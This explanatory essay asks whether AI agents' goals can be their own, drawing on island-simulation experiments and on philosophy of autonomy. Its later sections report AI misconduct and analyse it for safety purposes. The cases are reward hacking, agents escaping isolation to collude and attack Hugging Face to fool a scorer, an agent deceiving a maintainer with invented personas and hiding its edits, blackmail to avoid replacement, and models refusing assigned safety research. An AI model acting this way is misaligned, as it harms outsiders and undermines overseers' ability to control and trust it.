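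The notes clearly affected what the agents could do, although the researchers selected the three agents, and five tests of one agent's notes are not five independent cases. Agent 12 also had a harmful note, in which it recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing and advised itself not to waste time trying. This may be why it spent so many hours drawing on the ground. An agent can seem to prefer one activity because it is mistaken about the alternatives.

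Some agents learned to throw while jumping, which surprised the researchers, who didn't know that their simulator allowed it. OpenAI's Codex had added the necessary rule without being asked while writing the simulator's code. Six agents discovered the technique according to one passage of the paper, and seven recorded it according to another.

These tests support the claim that the agents learned something useful. They are weaker evidence for learning through play, because the comparison group had no experience at all. Agents that had spent 30 hours on assigned building exercises might have done just as well or better. The results are also little evidence of where the agents' goals came from, since a technique is equally useful whoever suggested looking for it.

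### Whether the island agents really had no goal

Digital Trends' *What does an AI agent do when it's left alone* (2026) reported that the agents "weren't given any instructions on what to do next". Nathan Cloos, quoted by Infobae, said the team had wanted as few constraints as possible.

The agents did have a persona file, modelled on OpenClaw's SOUL.md. In it, the researchers told Eko, "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." They added that it loved exploring and learning new things. The project's web page, *Is this Machine Playing?* (2026), describes the agent as having "a curious disposition and no goal". In a caption in the paper, the researchers wrote more plainly that they "ask it to be curious and to explore". That instruction is close to Szeider's prompt. An agent that follows such a file will tend to drop one activity and start another, which is part of what the researchers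 counted as play.

Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file to check how much it mattered. They also cut the system prompt to little more than the locations of the workspace and the instructions for using the world. In terms of the intervention test, they changed two sources at once and held the others fixed.

| What the agent received | Main 13 runs | Five reduced runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
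| A persona file describing it as curious and easily bored | Yes | No |
| A system prompt calling it "a being living in your world" | Yes | No |
| Memory files with advice on what to record | Yes | Yes |
| Messages telling it to continue doing whatever it wanted | Yes | Yes |
| Hourly resets | Yes | Yes |
| Named hills and movable objects | Yes | Yes |

The researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities when nobody told the agents that they were curious. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the goals didn't simply come from the persona file. But with five runs, only a large change would have been visible. If one agent in five normally takes up a particular activity, five agents will all miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The researchers also compared only the range of activities, so the result doesn't show that the agents pursued them in the same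 way or learned as much from them.

The memory files remained in place and were another source of direction. In one, headed "What I Know and I Can Do", the researchers had told the agent to separate what it had verified from what it only suspected, and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. Antonio Norelli, another of the researchers, told reporters that Eko had a rather scientific attitude, according to Infobae. Eko read the instructions on recording hypotheses at the start of every session, so it had been encouraged to form them.

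The agents also got ideas from the world. They could pick up, place and throw cubes, so building and throwing games were obvious things to try. Every observation listed the Peak and the Spire by name, and calling a hill the Spire strongly suggests climbing it.

None of this explains the sailboat or the memorial to the ring very well. Nobody stated those aims, and neither helps much with keeping good notes. So of the cases considered so far, the five reduced runs come closest to the grid cell for unsupervised agents with self-chosen goals. Whether such goals are an agent's own in any deeper sense is a separate question.

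### The same island with other models

The persona file didn't have the same effect on other models. The researchers also gave it to five agents running on GPT-5.5 in Codex and five running on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in Moonshot's own coding harness. Both groups took up far fewer activities than the Opus agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files than acting in the world.

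So the persona file seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for the Opus agents' range of activities. The model is the most likely explanation, though the harness also changed in these runs. A comparison within Claude Code avoids that problem. The researchers ran thirteen agents on each of two other Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, for ten hours. A language model then rated episodes from each run for signs of play, without being told which model had produced them. Opus 4.7's total score was about five times Haiku's on each of the four criteria, with Sonnet's in between. The totals cover all the episodes that the rating model found, so they partly reflect how much each agent did.

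The researchers also had to keep the agents from going idle. In the paper's appendix, they wrote that after a few hours an agent became less active and "often falls into idling loops", even though Claude Code shortened the conversation when it grew too long. Resetting the session every hour helped. Their conclusion that Eko "did not simply wait" is therefore true of an agent that a harness restarts every hour and prompts whenever it stops. The resets probably shaped the activities too. Each reset wiped agent 12's drawing from the ground, and the agent then looked through its list of earlier drawings and chose a subject that wasn't on it.

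The researchers also blocked some of what agents had chosen to do. In early runs, before the researchers isolated each agent, some agents read the world's source code or found and interacted with other runs. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. These agents turned their attention from the island to their own situation, which makes them more like Szeider's agents than the published island runs suggest.

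### Agents that mostly read and stopped there

No one appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments. The closest thing to an independent check, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), had a much less playful outcome. It gave ten models folders of realistic public-service records, such as city budget proposals or hospital staffing tables. The records contained problems to find, including overdue reviews and missing data. The agents could read and write files and run simple programs, taking one action per turn for up to 50 turns.

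The researchers used three open-ended prompts: "Do what you want," "Explore the environment and decide what to do," and "You have no assigned task." In 96.9% of these 1,800 runs, the agent read the records. In 80.3%, it wrote no file and carried on until it reached the limit on turns or time. Across the full set of runs, agents spent more than a quarter of all turns rereading files. When the researchers instead asked for a short summary of the files, the agent produced something in 86% of runs.

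With nine of the ten models, the agents mentioned at least one of the planted problems in 72% of open-ended runs but worked on one in only 4.3%. In about a third of all open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so Kozachek and Srivastava had to count a run as inactive even if the agent would have asked for one.

With these records, 18.7% of runs produced a file or a self-chosen task, compared with 16.0% of earlier runs in a nearly empty folder, so having more material to work on made little difference overall. The share varied much more by model, from zero for Google's Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, a small open model, though more than half of Apertus's runs ended with only filler text. The models ranked in much the same order in both settings.

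These results seem to conflict with Szeider's, in which agents kept busy with philosophy, even though Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both experiments. It developed a theme over ten cycles in all three of its runs for Szeider, but produced a file or a task of its own in only 32.2% of its runs with public-service records. The difference is partly due to what the researchers counted. Szeider classified whatever text an agent wrote, while Kozachek and Srivastava classed any run as idle if it reached the limit without writing a file. If an agent spent 50 turns reflecting on its own nature without writing a file, Szeider would classify this as recursive conceptualization, and Kozachek and Srivastava would class the run as idle.

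The models differed too. Most of those in the public-service test were small or fairly old by late 2026, and none was comparable to Opus 4.7. In a later set of runs, the researchers told agents to look at the files and "see what needs doing". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had replaced Sonnet 4 by then, worked on one of the planted problems in 87% of its runs, against 3.1% for the other nine models. It also wrote something that contradicted the records in 35% of its runs. That prompt gives more direction than "do what you want", but the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and the other models suggests that agents may be idle less often as models improve.

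The island experiment should be feasible to repeat, since Cloos and colleagues have released the simulator and estimated that all their runs cost about $8,000. The most informative version would leave out the persona file from the start, then blank the advice in the memory files and remove the hourly resets, one change at a time. If the agents kept drawing sailboats, the case for the model's training as the explanation would be considerably stronger.

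## Whether a goal can be an AI agent's own

Even if the island agents kept drawing sailboats in such a stripped-down experiment, a sceptic could still attribute the idea to the model's training. But people also get their goals from outside themselves. Genes make them want food and company, parents teach them to value prayer or piano practice, and employers assign them work. If a goal that comes from outside can't be one's own, hardly anyone has a goal of their own, so a system prompt may be no worse a source of goals than a parent.

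Philosophers have several answers to this objection, and they disagree about whether the source of a goal matters. One example is enough to compare them. An operator puts an agent in a simulated world with some cubes and gives it only the instruction "Be curious". The agent tries a few things, starts building towers, and is still building them a month later.

### Employers, genes and parents

The objection is easiest to answer in the case of employers. An accountant prepares tax returns because her employer tells her to, but she follows her employer's instructions because she wants a salary, so her goal traces back to something she wants. The shop agent's goal traces back to the operator's instruction about profit. One could trace it further, to the agent's habit of following instructions, but a developer trained that habit into the model to make it useful to customers.

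Genes also differ from prompts in that natural selection has no purposes, so nobody intended people to like sugar, whereas developers and operators make agents to serve their own purposes. Drawing on Aristotle, Fourie (2025) treats advanced AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment. But being made for a purpose doesn't settle who owns a goal. If a couple has a child because they need someone to take over the farm, that doesn't make the child's goals the parents' own.

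Upbringing makes it hard to distinguish human goals from AI goals, because parents, like operators, intend particular goals and often succeed in instilling them. But a child can grow up and reject those goals. Chai and Railton (2026) draw a similar contrast in *Agency in Humans and AI*. They write that operators currently specify most of the goals of AI systems, which are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans, while humans and other natural agents also revise their end goals. They suggest that this is useful because fixed responses, though they take little thought and work well in familiar conditions, make an agent less able to adapt and explore. Their idea of agency doesn't require goals to come from outside, so this difference between humans and AI systems could disappear.

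The tower-building agent is hard to classify. The operator's instruction to "be curious" doesn't specify an end goal the way a passenger's destination does for a driverless car. The agent may build towers to satisfy its curiosity, or it may now build them for their own sake, and the instruction is compatible with both.

### Standing behind a goal

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a desire's source matters less than whether the person wants to be moved by it. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and takes the drug against his own will, while the willing addict is happy with it and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it to act, and he included animals and very young children.

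Gerald Dworkin defended a related account in which autonomy is the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. In early papers he also required "procedural independence", meaning that nobody has distorted this reflection through hypnosis, manipulation or similar means.

On endorsement accounts, a goal that comes from a person's upbringing can still be their own. A woman whose parents made her learn the piano owns the goal of playing well if she endorses it now.

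Suppose the operator asks the tower-building agent whether it wants to go on, and it writes that the towers have taught it how cubes balance and that it would be sorry to stop. If this reply is a real endorsement, the goal is the agent's own. But a language model can easily write warmly about almost any activity, and the instruction to be curious may have produced both the towers and the reply.

The intervention test can probe whether an agent endorses its goal. An experimenter could ask 20 copies of the agent "Are you glad you took up towers?" and another 20 "Haven't you wasted a month on towers?" If 19 of the first group stand by the towers and only three of the second do, the distance is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8, and the endorsement depends mostly on how the question is worded. The case that the goal is the agent's own would be stronger if both groups gave similar answers and the copies that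 rejected towers then gave them up, since approval means little if it never affects what the agent does.

Endorsement accounts also have a well-known problem when applied to people. Gary Watson pointed out in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the whole person wants. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. That may be right, but the pianist's parents probably also taught her to approve of hard work. Her approval has the same outside source as her goal, much as the agent's does. Anyone who thinks her goal is her own but the agent's is not needs a reason other than endorsement.

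### Manipulation and history

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the standard case against relying on endorsement alone. Ann is a philosopher who formed her values over the years in the usual way. She works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but cares about many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he has brainwashers secretly remove her competing values and install copies of Ann's. The next day Beth examines her new values and endorses them completely.

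Ann and Beth now think alike, so an account based only on their present attitudes has to treat them alike. Mele held that Beth's new values aren't her own in the way Ann's are, because she acquired them through a process that bypassed her ability to assess and control what she values, and she can't get rid of them. On this view, most upbringing is harmless, because a child's judgement develops along with the values, and teenagers use it to assess them. Indoctrination that stops this judgement from developing is closer to what happened to Beth.

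Researchers can do something quite like brainwashing to a language model. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity inside one of the Claude models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things. If someone had amplified a pattern for towers, then on a historical account, this would count against the agent's ownership of the goal, however happily the agent endorsed it. By contrast, a model reads a prompt and can refuse or reinterpret it. The instruction "Be curious" is also a very weak explanation for a month of building towers.

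Training is harder to classify than either. Beth had values and judgement before the brainwashers arrived, but an untrained model is just more or less random numbers, so training has no earlier agent to bypass. Mele's later book *Free Will and Luck* (2006) has a closer parallel. In a world where the past fixes everything that follows, a goddess named Diana assembles a zygote because she has worked out that it will grow into Ernie, who will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally and weighs his reasons as well as anyone does.

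Mele meant the case as a problem for people who think free will can exist in such a world. It is also a problem for anyone who denies that the towers were the agent's own goal merely because a company built the model. If Ernie's goals are his own, having a designer doesn't rule out owning one's goals. Ernie's claim is weaker than the agent's in one respect, because Diana planned his act and nobody planned the towers. But he had decades to change his mind. So whether the agent could have dropped the towers for a reason matters more than who trained it.

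### Purposes that come from outside

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of his *Mind & Language* paper, Shea (2026) argues that AI agents and living things, unlike rocks and glaciers, both have purposes, but of fundamentally different kinds. Organisms have purposes of their own, while current AI agents act for purposes that others impose on them.

Shea applies this even to AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't want, so it would also apply to the towers. The operator never mentioned them, so they may well be a self-chosen goal under the definition used so far, but they still wouldn't be the agent's own purpose.

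His positive criterion concerns how purposes arise. He writes that in nature they arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and that this doesn't happen in current AI systems. A bacterium might be an example of such synergy. It swims towards sugar, and the sugar keeps it alive to pursue that goal again, so its behaviour helps explain why the goal exists. Building towers doesn't sustain the agent in this way, because the agent runs for as long as the operator pays, whether it builds or sits idle. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) similarly argue in *Transforming Agency* that a language model is not an autonomous agent, partly because it is not the product of its own activity.

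Shea doesn't think that only living matter can have purposes of its own. He sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could develop them, and he thinks developers can still choose to build powerful tools instead. If the bacterium is the right model, the trading agent that had to earn its daily rent or be deleted might be such a hint, although its designer invented the rent.

A criterion based on survival would need care when applied to people. A painter who ruins his health for his art has a goal that works against his survival, yet it is as much his own as any goal. A defender could reply that the painter's capacity for having goals came from a history of staying alive, even if this goal doesn't help him do so. But then an individual goal doesn't have to meet the criterion, and it becomes less clear what it would take for the towers to meet it.

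### What a system was selected for and what it wants

The AI researcher Richard Ngo instead distinguishes a system's design objectives, the things that designers or evolution selected it to do well, from the goals the agent itself wants to achieve. Evolution gave insects instincts that sustain complicated societies, but this doesn't mean any ant wants a society.

Developers select language models for predicting text and then for giving useful answers, not for building towers. So if the agent has the goal of building towers at all, that goal is its own in Ngo's sense. Shea could accept these facts and still deny that the purpose is the agent's own, because Shea asks where the purpose ultimately comes from, while Ngo asks whether a goal guides the agent's thinking.

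In Ngo's view, wanting something requires more than purposeful-looking behaviour. He lists six abilities, each a matter of degree: understanding that one is part of the world, planning, judging plans by their outcomes, considering distant and long-term effects, acting as a unified whole, and adapting plans when circumstances change. A tower-building agent that gathers cubes before it starts, and looks for more when it runs out, shows some planning and flexibility but may not consider distant effects at all.

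How a system learned may also matter. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of agency to argue that reinforcement learning can give rise to goals but supervised learning, which trains a model to match supplied answers rather than to earn rewards, can't. Developers of language-model agents commonly use both, so the fact that a model first learned by predicting words doesn't show that it has no goals. But nobody rewarded this agent for towers, so an account of how reward produces goals would have to explain how a goal can extend to something the reward never covered.

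### Five dimensions

Asking whether a goal is the agent's own may be too coarse a question. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency along five dimensions, so one system can rank above another on some and below it on others. The right-hand column applies these dimensions to the tower-building agent.

| Dimension | What it involves | The tower-building agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and maintaining them against disturbance | Present if it rebuilds fallen towers |
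| Autonomy | Acting without being prompted, then learning and developing new goals | Needs a harness to keep it going, but may have developed a new goal |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Low, because its world is simulated |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time | Some, if it collects cubes before stacking them |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them | Unclear |

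The autonomy dimension combines the two meanings that Luck and d'Inverno kept apart. A system has minimal autonomy if it can start acting without someone activating it. It has high autonomy if it also learns enough to develop goals that its designer didn't intentionally give it. A cat meets both conditions, while a backup script on a timer meets at most the first. Combining the two works for animals because they usually go together, but a single autonomy score could hide which of them an AI agent has.

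The word "intentionally" also makes the standard easy to meet. The agent could qualify even if its training made its interest in towers almost inevitable, because no designer deliberately gave it that interest. Dung also uses "goal" in a modest sense. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he counts a system as having a goal if saying so helps predict or explain its behaviour.

The last dimension also involves endorsement. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then revise or endorse them. He assumes that this doesn't require consciousness, though he acknowledges that the assumption is controversial. He also leaves open whether a simpler system could own its reasons in some other way. An agent could therefore have goals, even new ones, without being able to endorse any of them.

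### Whether an agent would change its final goal

Chai and Railton's contrast between people and AI systems depends on the ability to revise end goals. Several writers on AI risk, including Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, have argued that a rational agent would resist revising its end goals, because it judges every option by its current goals and giving up an end goal is usually a bad way to achieve it.

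Suppose the agent's only final goal is to build as many towers as possible. It expects to build 1,000 more if it keeps this goal and 20 more if it switches to drawing patterns. It compares the two futures by counting towers, so it keeps the goal. The pleasure it might later take in patterns doesn't affect the choice, because it doesn't care about patterns yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another defender of this view, used the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to die and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

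Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might change its goal if others could read that goal and would refuse to cooperate with an agent obsessed with towers, or if it had preferences about which goals to have. In both cases, the agent would be changing one goal to serve another that it already held.

In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig argues that the case for a fixed final goal relies on questionable assumptions about goals and values. He uses "autonomy" in the stronger of Luck and d'Inverno's two senses, which he connects with Kant's idea of being able to "give oneself the law". He contends that an AI might well change its final goal as it developed a general understanding of the world and itself, as humans do. He claims only that this is possible in principle, not that anyone can build such a system now.

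One assumption that looks vulnerable is that the goal is clear enough to measure every option against. "Build towers" doesn't specify whether two stacked cubes are a tower, or whether a tower in a second simulation counts. As the agent learns more, it has to decide what the goal covers, and over time these decisions could lead it to a goal its earlier self wouldn't have recognised. People often change this way. A law student who wanted to help the poor may end up loving legal argument for its own sake without ever having weighed one goal against the other.

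Supporters of Omohundro and Bostrom can reply that this is drift, which a capable agent would foresee and take precautions against. The reply works well for an agent with one explicit goal that it knows it has, but today's language-model agents are not much like that. Their aims are spread across a prompt, notes and the effects of training, and an aim can vanish when the harness shortens a conversation. This shows how easily an aim can change, but an agent that loses one by accident has neither resisted the change nor chosen it.

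The accounts of ownership also disagree on this dispute. An agent that defended its towers against every argument might fully satisfy Frankfurt's account, but by Totschnig's standard, an agent whose goal can't change isn't autonomous.

### What an observer could check

The agent's behaviour can answer some of these questions. To test whether the towers still serve the agent's curiosity, an experimenter could, for example, give it a complete record of how every possible stack behaves, so that building one teaches it nothing. If it loses interest, tower-building was a subgoal of the operator's instruction. If it continues, it may want towers for their own sake or may only be acting out of habit.

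To address a similar problem with rats, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, separately make the food unpleasant, and see whether the rat still presses. A rat that stops was pressing for the food, while a heavily trained rat often continues out of habit. A second experiment could test whether the agent stacks cubes out of habit or because it wants towers. If the cubes become too slippery to stack in the usual way, an agent that wants towers should look for another method, while one with only a habit should repeat the old movements.

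An observer can also partly see whether an agent's goals are coherent. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that an agent needs some way to stop its goals from undermining one another. A person at a buffet weighs the food against what friends will think, and needs to do so fairly consistently to achieve either aim. An agent that keeps taking its towers apart to draw patterns, and its patterns apart to build towers, doesn't have much unity of purpose. Accounts that define goals by patterns of behaviour automatically include some coherence, while those that define goals by representations inside the system have to add it as a further condition.

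Behaviour is less useful for finding out what produces the towers. The model may store a goal and work towards it, or it may keep predicting what a curious character would do next. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish the appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise them. A researcher with access to the model's internals might look for a pattern that represents towers as something to build, then suppress that pattern. If the agent no longer built towers unprompted but could still build one on request, the pattern would look more like a goal than a skill.

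| Question | What behaviour can show | What else is needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the agent want towers? | Whether it overcomes obstacles and keeps building when towers teach it nothing | Whether a stored goal produces the behaviour |
| Does it endorse the goal? | Whether its answers are stable and affect what it does | Whether the states behind its answers also drive the building |
| Did the goal bypass its judgement? | Whether it can drop the goal now | A record of training, prompts and any tampering |
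| Is the purpose its own in Shea's sense? | Very little | How its purposes arose and what keeps it running |

A perfect map of the agent's internals wouldn't be enough to answer the last two questions either. The morning after the procedure, Beth's brain could match Ann's in every relevant respect, and only someone who knew what the dean had done could tell them apart.

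## Which kind of autonomy matters for risk

An agent can do serious harm whether or not its purposes are its own by Shea's criterion. Someone whose data an agent has copied will probably care more about whether anyone could have stopped it and whether it was pursuing a goal its operator never requested. Even an agent given an ordinary task can come to pursue goals that nobody specified.

### How an assigned goal leads to other aims

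Any goal that takes more than one step requires subgoals, and operators rarely list the ones they would object to. Bruce Schneier, a cybersecurity expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, gave the Turkish news agency Anadolu a hypothetical example in which an agent has to book a seat on a full flight and hacks the airline's database to get one. Suppose the waiting list offers a 30% chance of a seat and a break-in offers 95%. An agent that ranks each action *a* only by P(success | *a*) will break in. Its user would rank the actions by something more like this:

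value(*a*) = P(success | *a*) × *V* − *H*(*a*)

Here *V* is the value of the seat and *H*(*a*) is the harm the action does. If the seat is worth 100 and the break-in does 1,000 units of harm, the waiting list scores 30 and the break-in scores −905. An agent with the same goal would prefer the break-in if it counted harm at less than 6.5% of its real size. Developers train models to give weight to harm, so most agents would presumably join the waiting list.

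An agent may also adopt instrumental goals, such as getting money, information or access to computers. These goals help with tasks as different as selling snacks and cataloguing mosses, and an agent can't complete either task if someone switches it off. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, agents with quite different assignments could all start gathering resources or resisting shutdown.

Not every agent will try to get a resource that is useful for many goals. A snack-selling agent would gain little from a data centre, and its operator would probably shut it down for trying to seize one. The incentive to seize resources is stronger when the task is very hard, legitimate methods have failed and the agent still has a large budget.

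Training can also produce aims that nobody wrote. Developers reward a model according to a score meant to measure success at the task, such as the number of tests its program passes, and the model may learn to raise the score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example of a boat-racing program that learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

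Impossible tasks make this worse. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a failure scores 0, and graders catch a cheat with probability *d* and score it 0. Honest work on an impossible task always scores 0, while cheating scores 1 − *d* on average. Even if graders catch 99 cheats out of 100, cheating still comes out ahead. But if developers give a score of *r* to a model that stops and reports the problem, stopping pays better whenever

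*r* > 1 − *d*

With *d* = 0.9, any credit above 0.1 is enough. The inequality describes what training rewards, and a model can pick up the habit without calculating anything. The model may then keep trying to raise scores in tests that have no effect on its training.

The aim of raising a score falls between a given goal and a self-chosen one. Developers build the score to measure the task, but nobody wants the agent to pursue the score at the task's expense. This aim is further from the operator's instruction than an ordinary subgoal, because an agent can raise its score while doing nothing for the task.

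### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. They found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the intended weakness (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents therefore had an assigned goal and an explicit restriction on how to reach it.

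Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%) before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents so that they couldn't communicate, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared part of the company's systems. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, running their own commands on its servers and obtaining some private data. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and most or all of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

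Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of starting to communicate, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Early accounts, such as a July report in Fortune (2026), instead said the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test.

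The investigators had AI agents label the motives that 100 of the attackers expressed in their written reasoning around the time they joined. An attacker could have more than one motive.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
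| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting their target software reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI explained that its version checked only the flag, so the many agents that already had the right flag gained nothing from the attack. This is an unusually clear case of pursuing a score in place of a task, because the agents had given up on the assigned exercise.

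Of all the aims in the incident, the desire to help the group is the most likely to have been self-chosen, because it is harder to explain as a step towards an assigned goal. Some agents ran risky experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from the results. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that gives up its chance of completing its task to help others isn't serving the goal it was given.

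No person wanted the agents to help one another cheat, but the behavior had clear sources. Other agents requested these sacrifices and sometimes pressed for them. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes this habit spread to settings where it had forbidden communication.

Agents often noted that the attack was outside their assignment, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain it. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents active in the shared messages as the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person.

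The evidence on motive has limits. The investigators had six days and over a thousand very long records, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, do most of the reading. They found errors in its work and didn't check the motive labels in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behaviour.

The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's own review found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had reinforced it. The company was reviewing itself, but the conclusion is unflattering to it.

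OpenAI also reported that the internal model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and system prompt. Training alone evidently didn't determine how often the model attacked. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so it's unclear which change helped more.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

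The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar problem in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

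| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went wrong in this way. These failures weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure one of the project's maintainers, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

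AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task, without being told to deceive anyone. The agent also had no instructions against targeting outsiders, and in some runs a prompt error led it to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the published prompt and judged that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. A commenter on his post pointed out that the prompt also included instructions not to give up and to "try different methods and tools" if the first approach failed.

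The loophole explanation fits this case better than it fits the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents had an explicit restriction and discussed it at length. It still doesn't fully explain this case, because AISI found that some agents went outside the task even when their instructions were correct. The institute also couldn't determine when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so some agents may have deceived people they thought were part of the exercise.

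### When the agent's goal conflicts with the operator's

In both incidents, the organisation running the test assigned the agents' goals. Anthropic had studied a sharper conflict in June 2025, in an experiment on what it called agentic misalignment. Its researchers placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company and gave them access to its email. In the best-known scenario, the agent learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

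The researchers varied whether the agent's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. In the conflict version, the agent's system prompt gave it the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness, while the company was turning towards international markets.

| Conflict with the assigned goal | Threat of replacement | What the agents did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80% |
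| Yes | No | In a separate scenario, many models leaked confidential documents |
| No | Yes | Many models still resorted to blackmail |
| No | No | No model resorted to blackmail |

When the agent's assigned goal conflicted with the company's direction, blackmail was a means to that goal. An agent instructed to serve American industry, in a company that was abandoning that aim, could best serve it by staying in place. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of instrumental goal, and it doesn't require a self-chosen goal.

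Blackmail is much harder to explain as a way of protecting the assigned goal when there is no conflict, because the researchers had indicated that the replacement would pursue the same goals. In an earlier test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values. Avoiding replacement did little for the assigned work in that case, so the agent may have wanted to continue existing even though nobody had given it that aim. But Anthropic had instructed it in the prompt to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, which at least suggested that it had something to protect.

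The scenarios were also highly contrived. The researchers closed off most other options and made the affair obvious, so a model that was good at continuing stories could recognise the kind of story and play its part. Claude Opus 4's behaviour is some evidence against that explanation. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs in which its reasoning described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of runs in which its reasoning described it as a test. If it had only been playing a part, its belief about whether the situation was real should have mattered less.

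Newer models have done better in these tests. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported almost no such behaviour, though the model often recognised that it was being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four advanced models working as coding assistants in an AI lab would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research. Their reasons included concern about the direction of the research and about taking part in their own training.

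In these refusals, the agent's aims also conflict with what its operator wants, but the operator can see a refusal and respond to it. The results provide little evidence about score-seeking. Mythos 5, a later model from the same company, took most of the unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded.

### Four kinds of harm

Both senses of autonomy can contribute to harm, but how much each one matters depends on the kind of harm.

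| Harm | Does it require unsupervised operation? | Does it require a self-chosen goal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse by an operator | No, but unsupervised agents let one person do more | No |
| Accident or overreach | Usually, at least when the agent takes the harmful step | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not for a temporary loss; disputed for a lasting one |
| Unclear responsibility | It requires some freedom to choose the means | No, but such a goal makes the problem harder |

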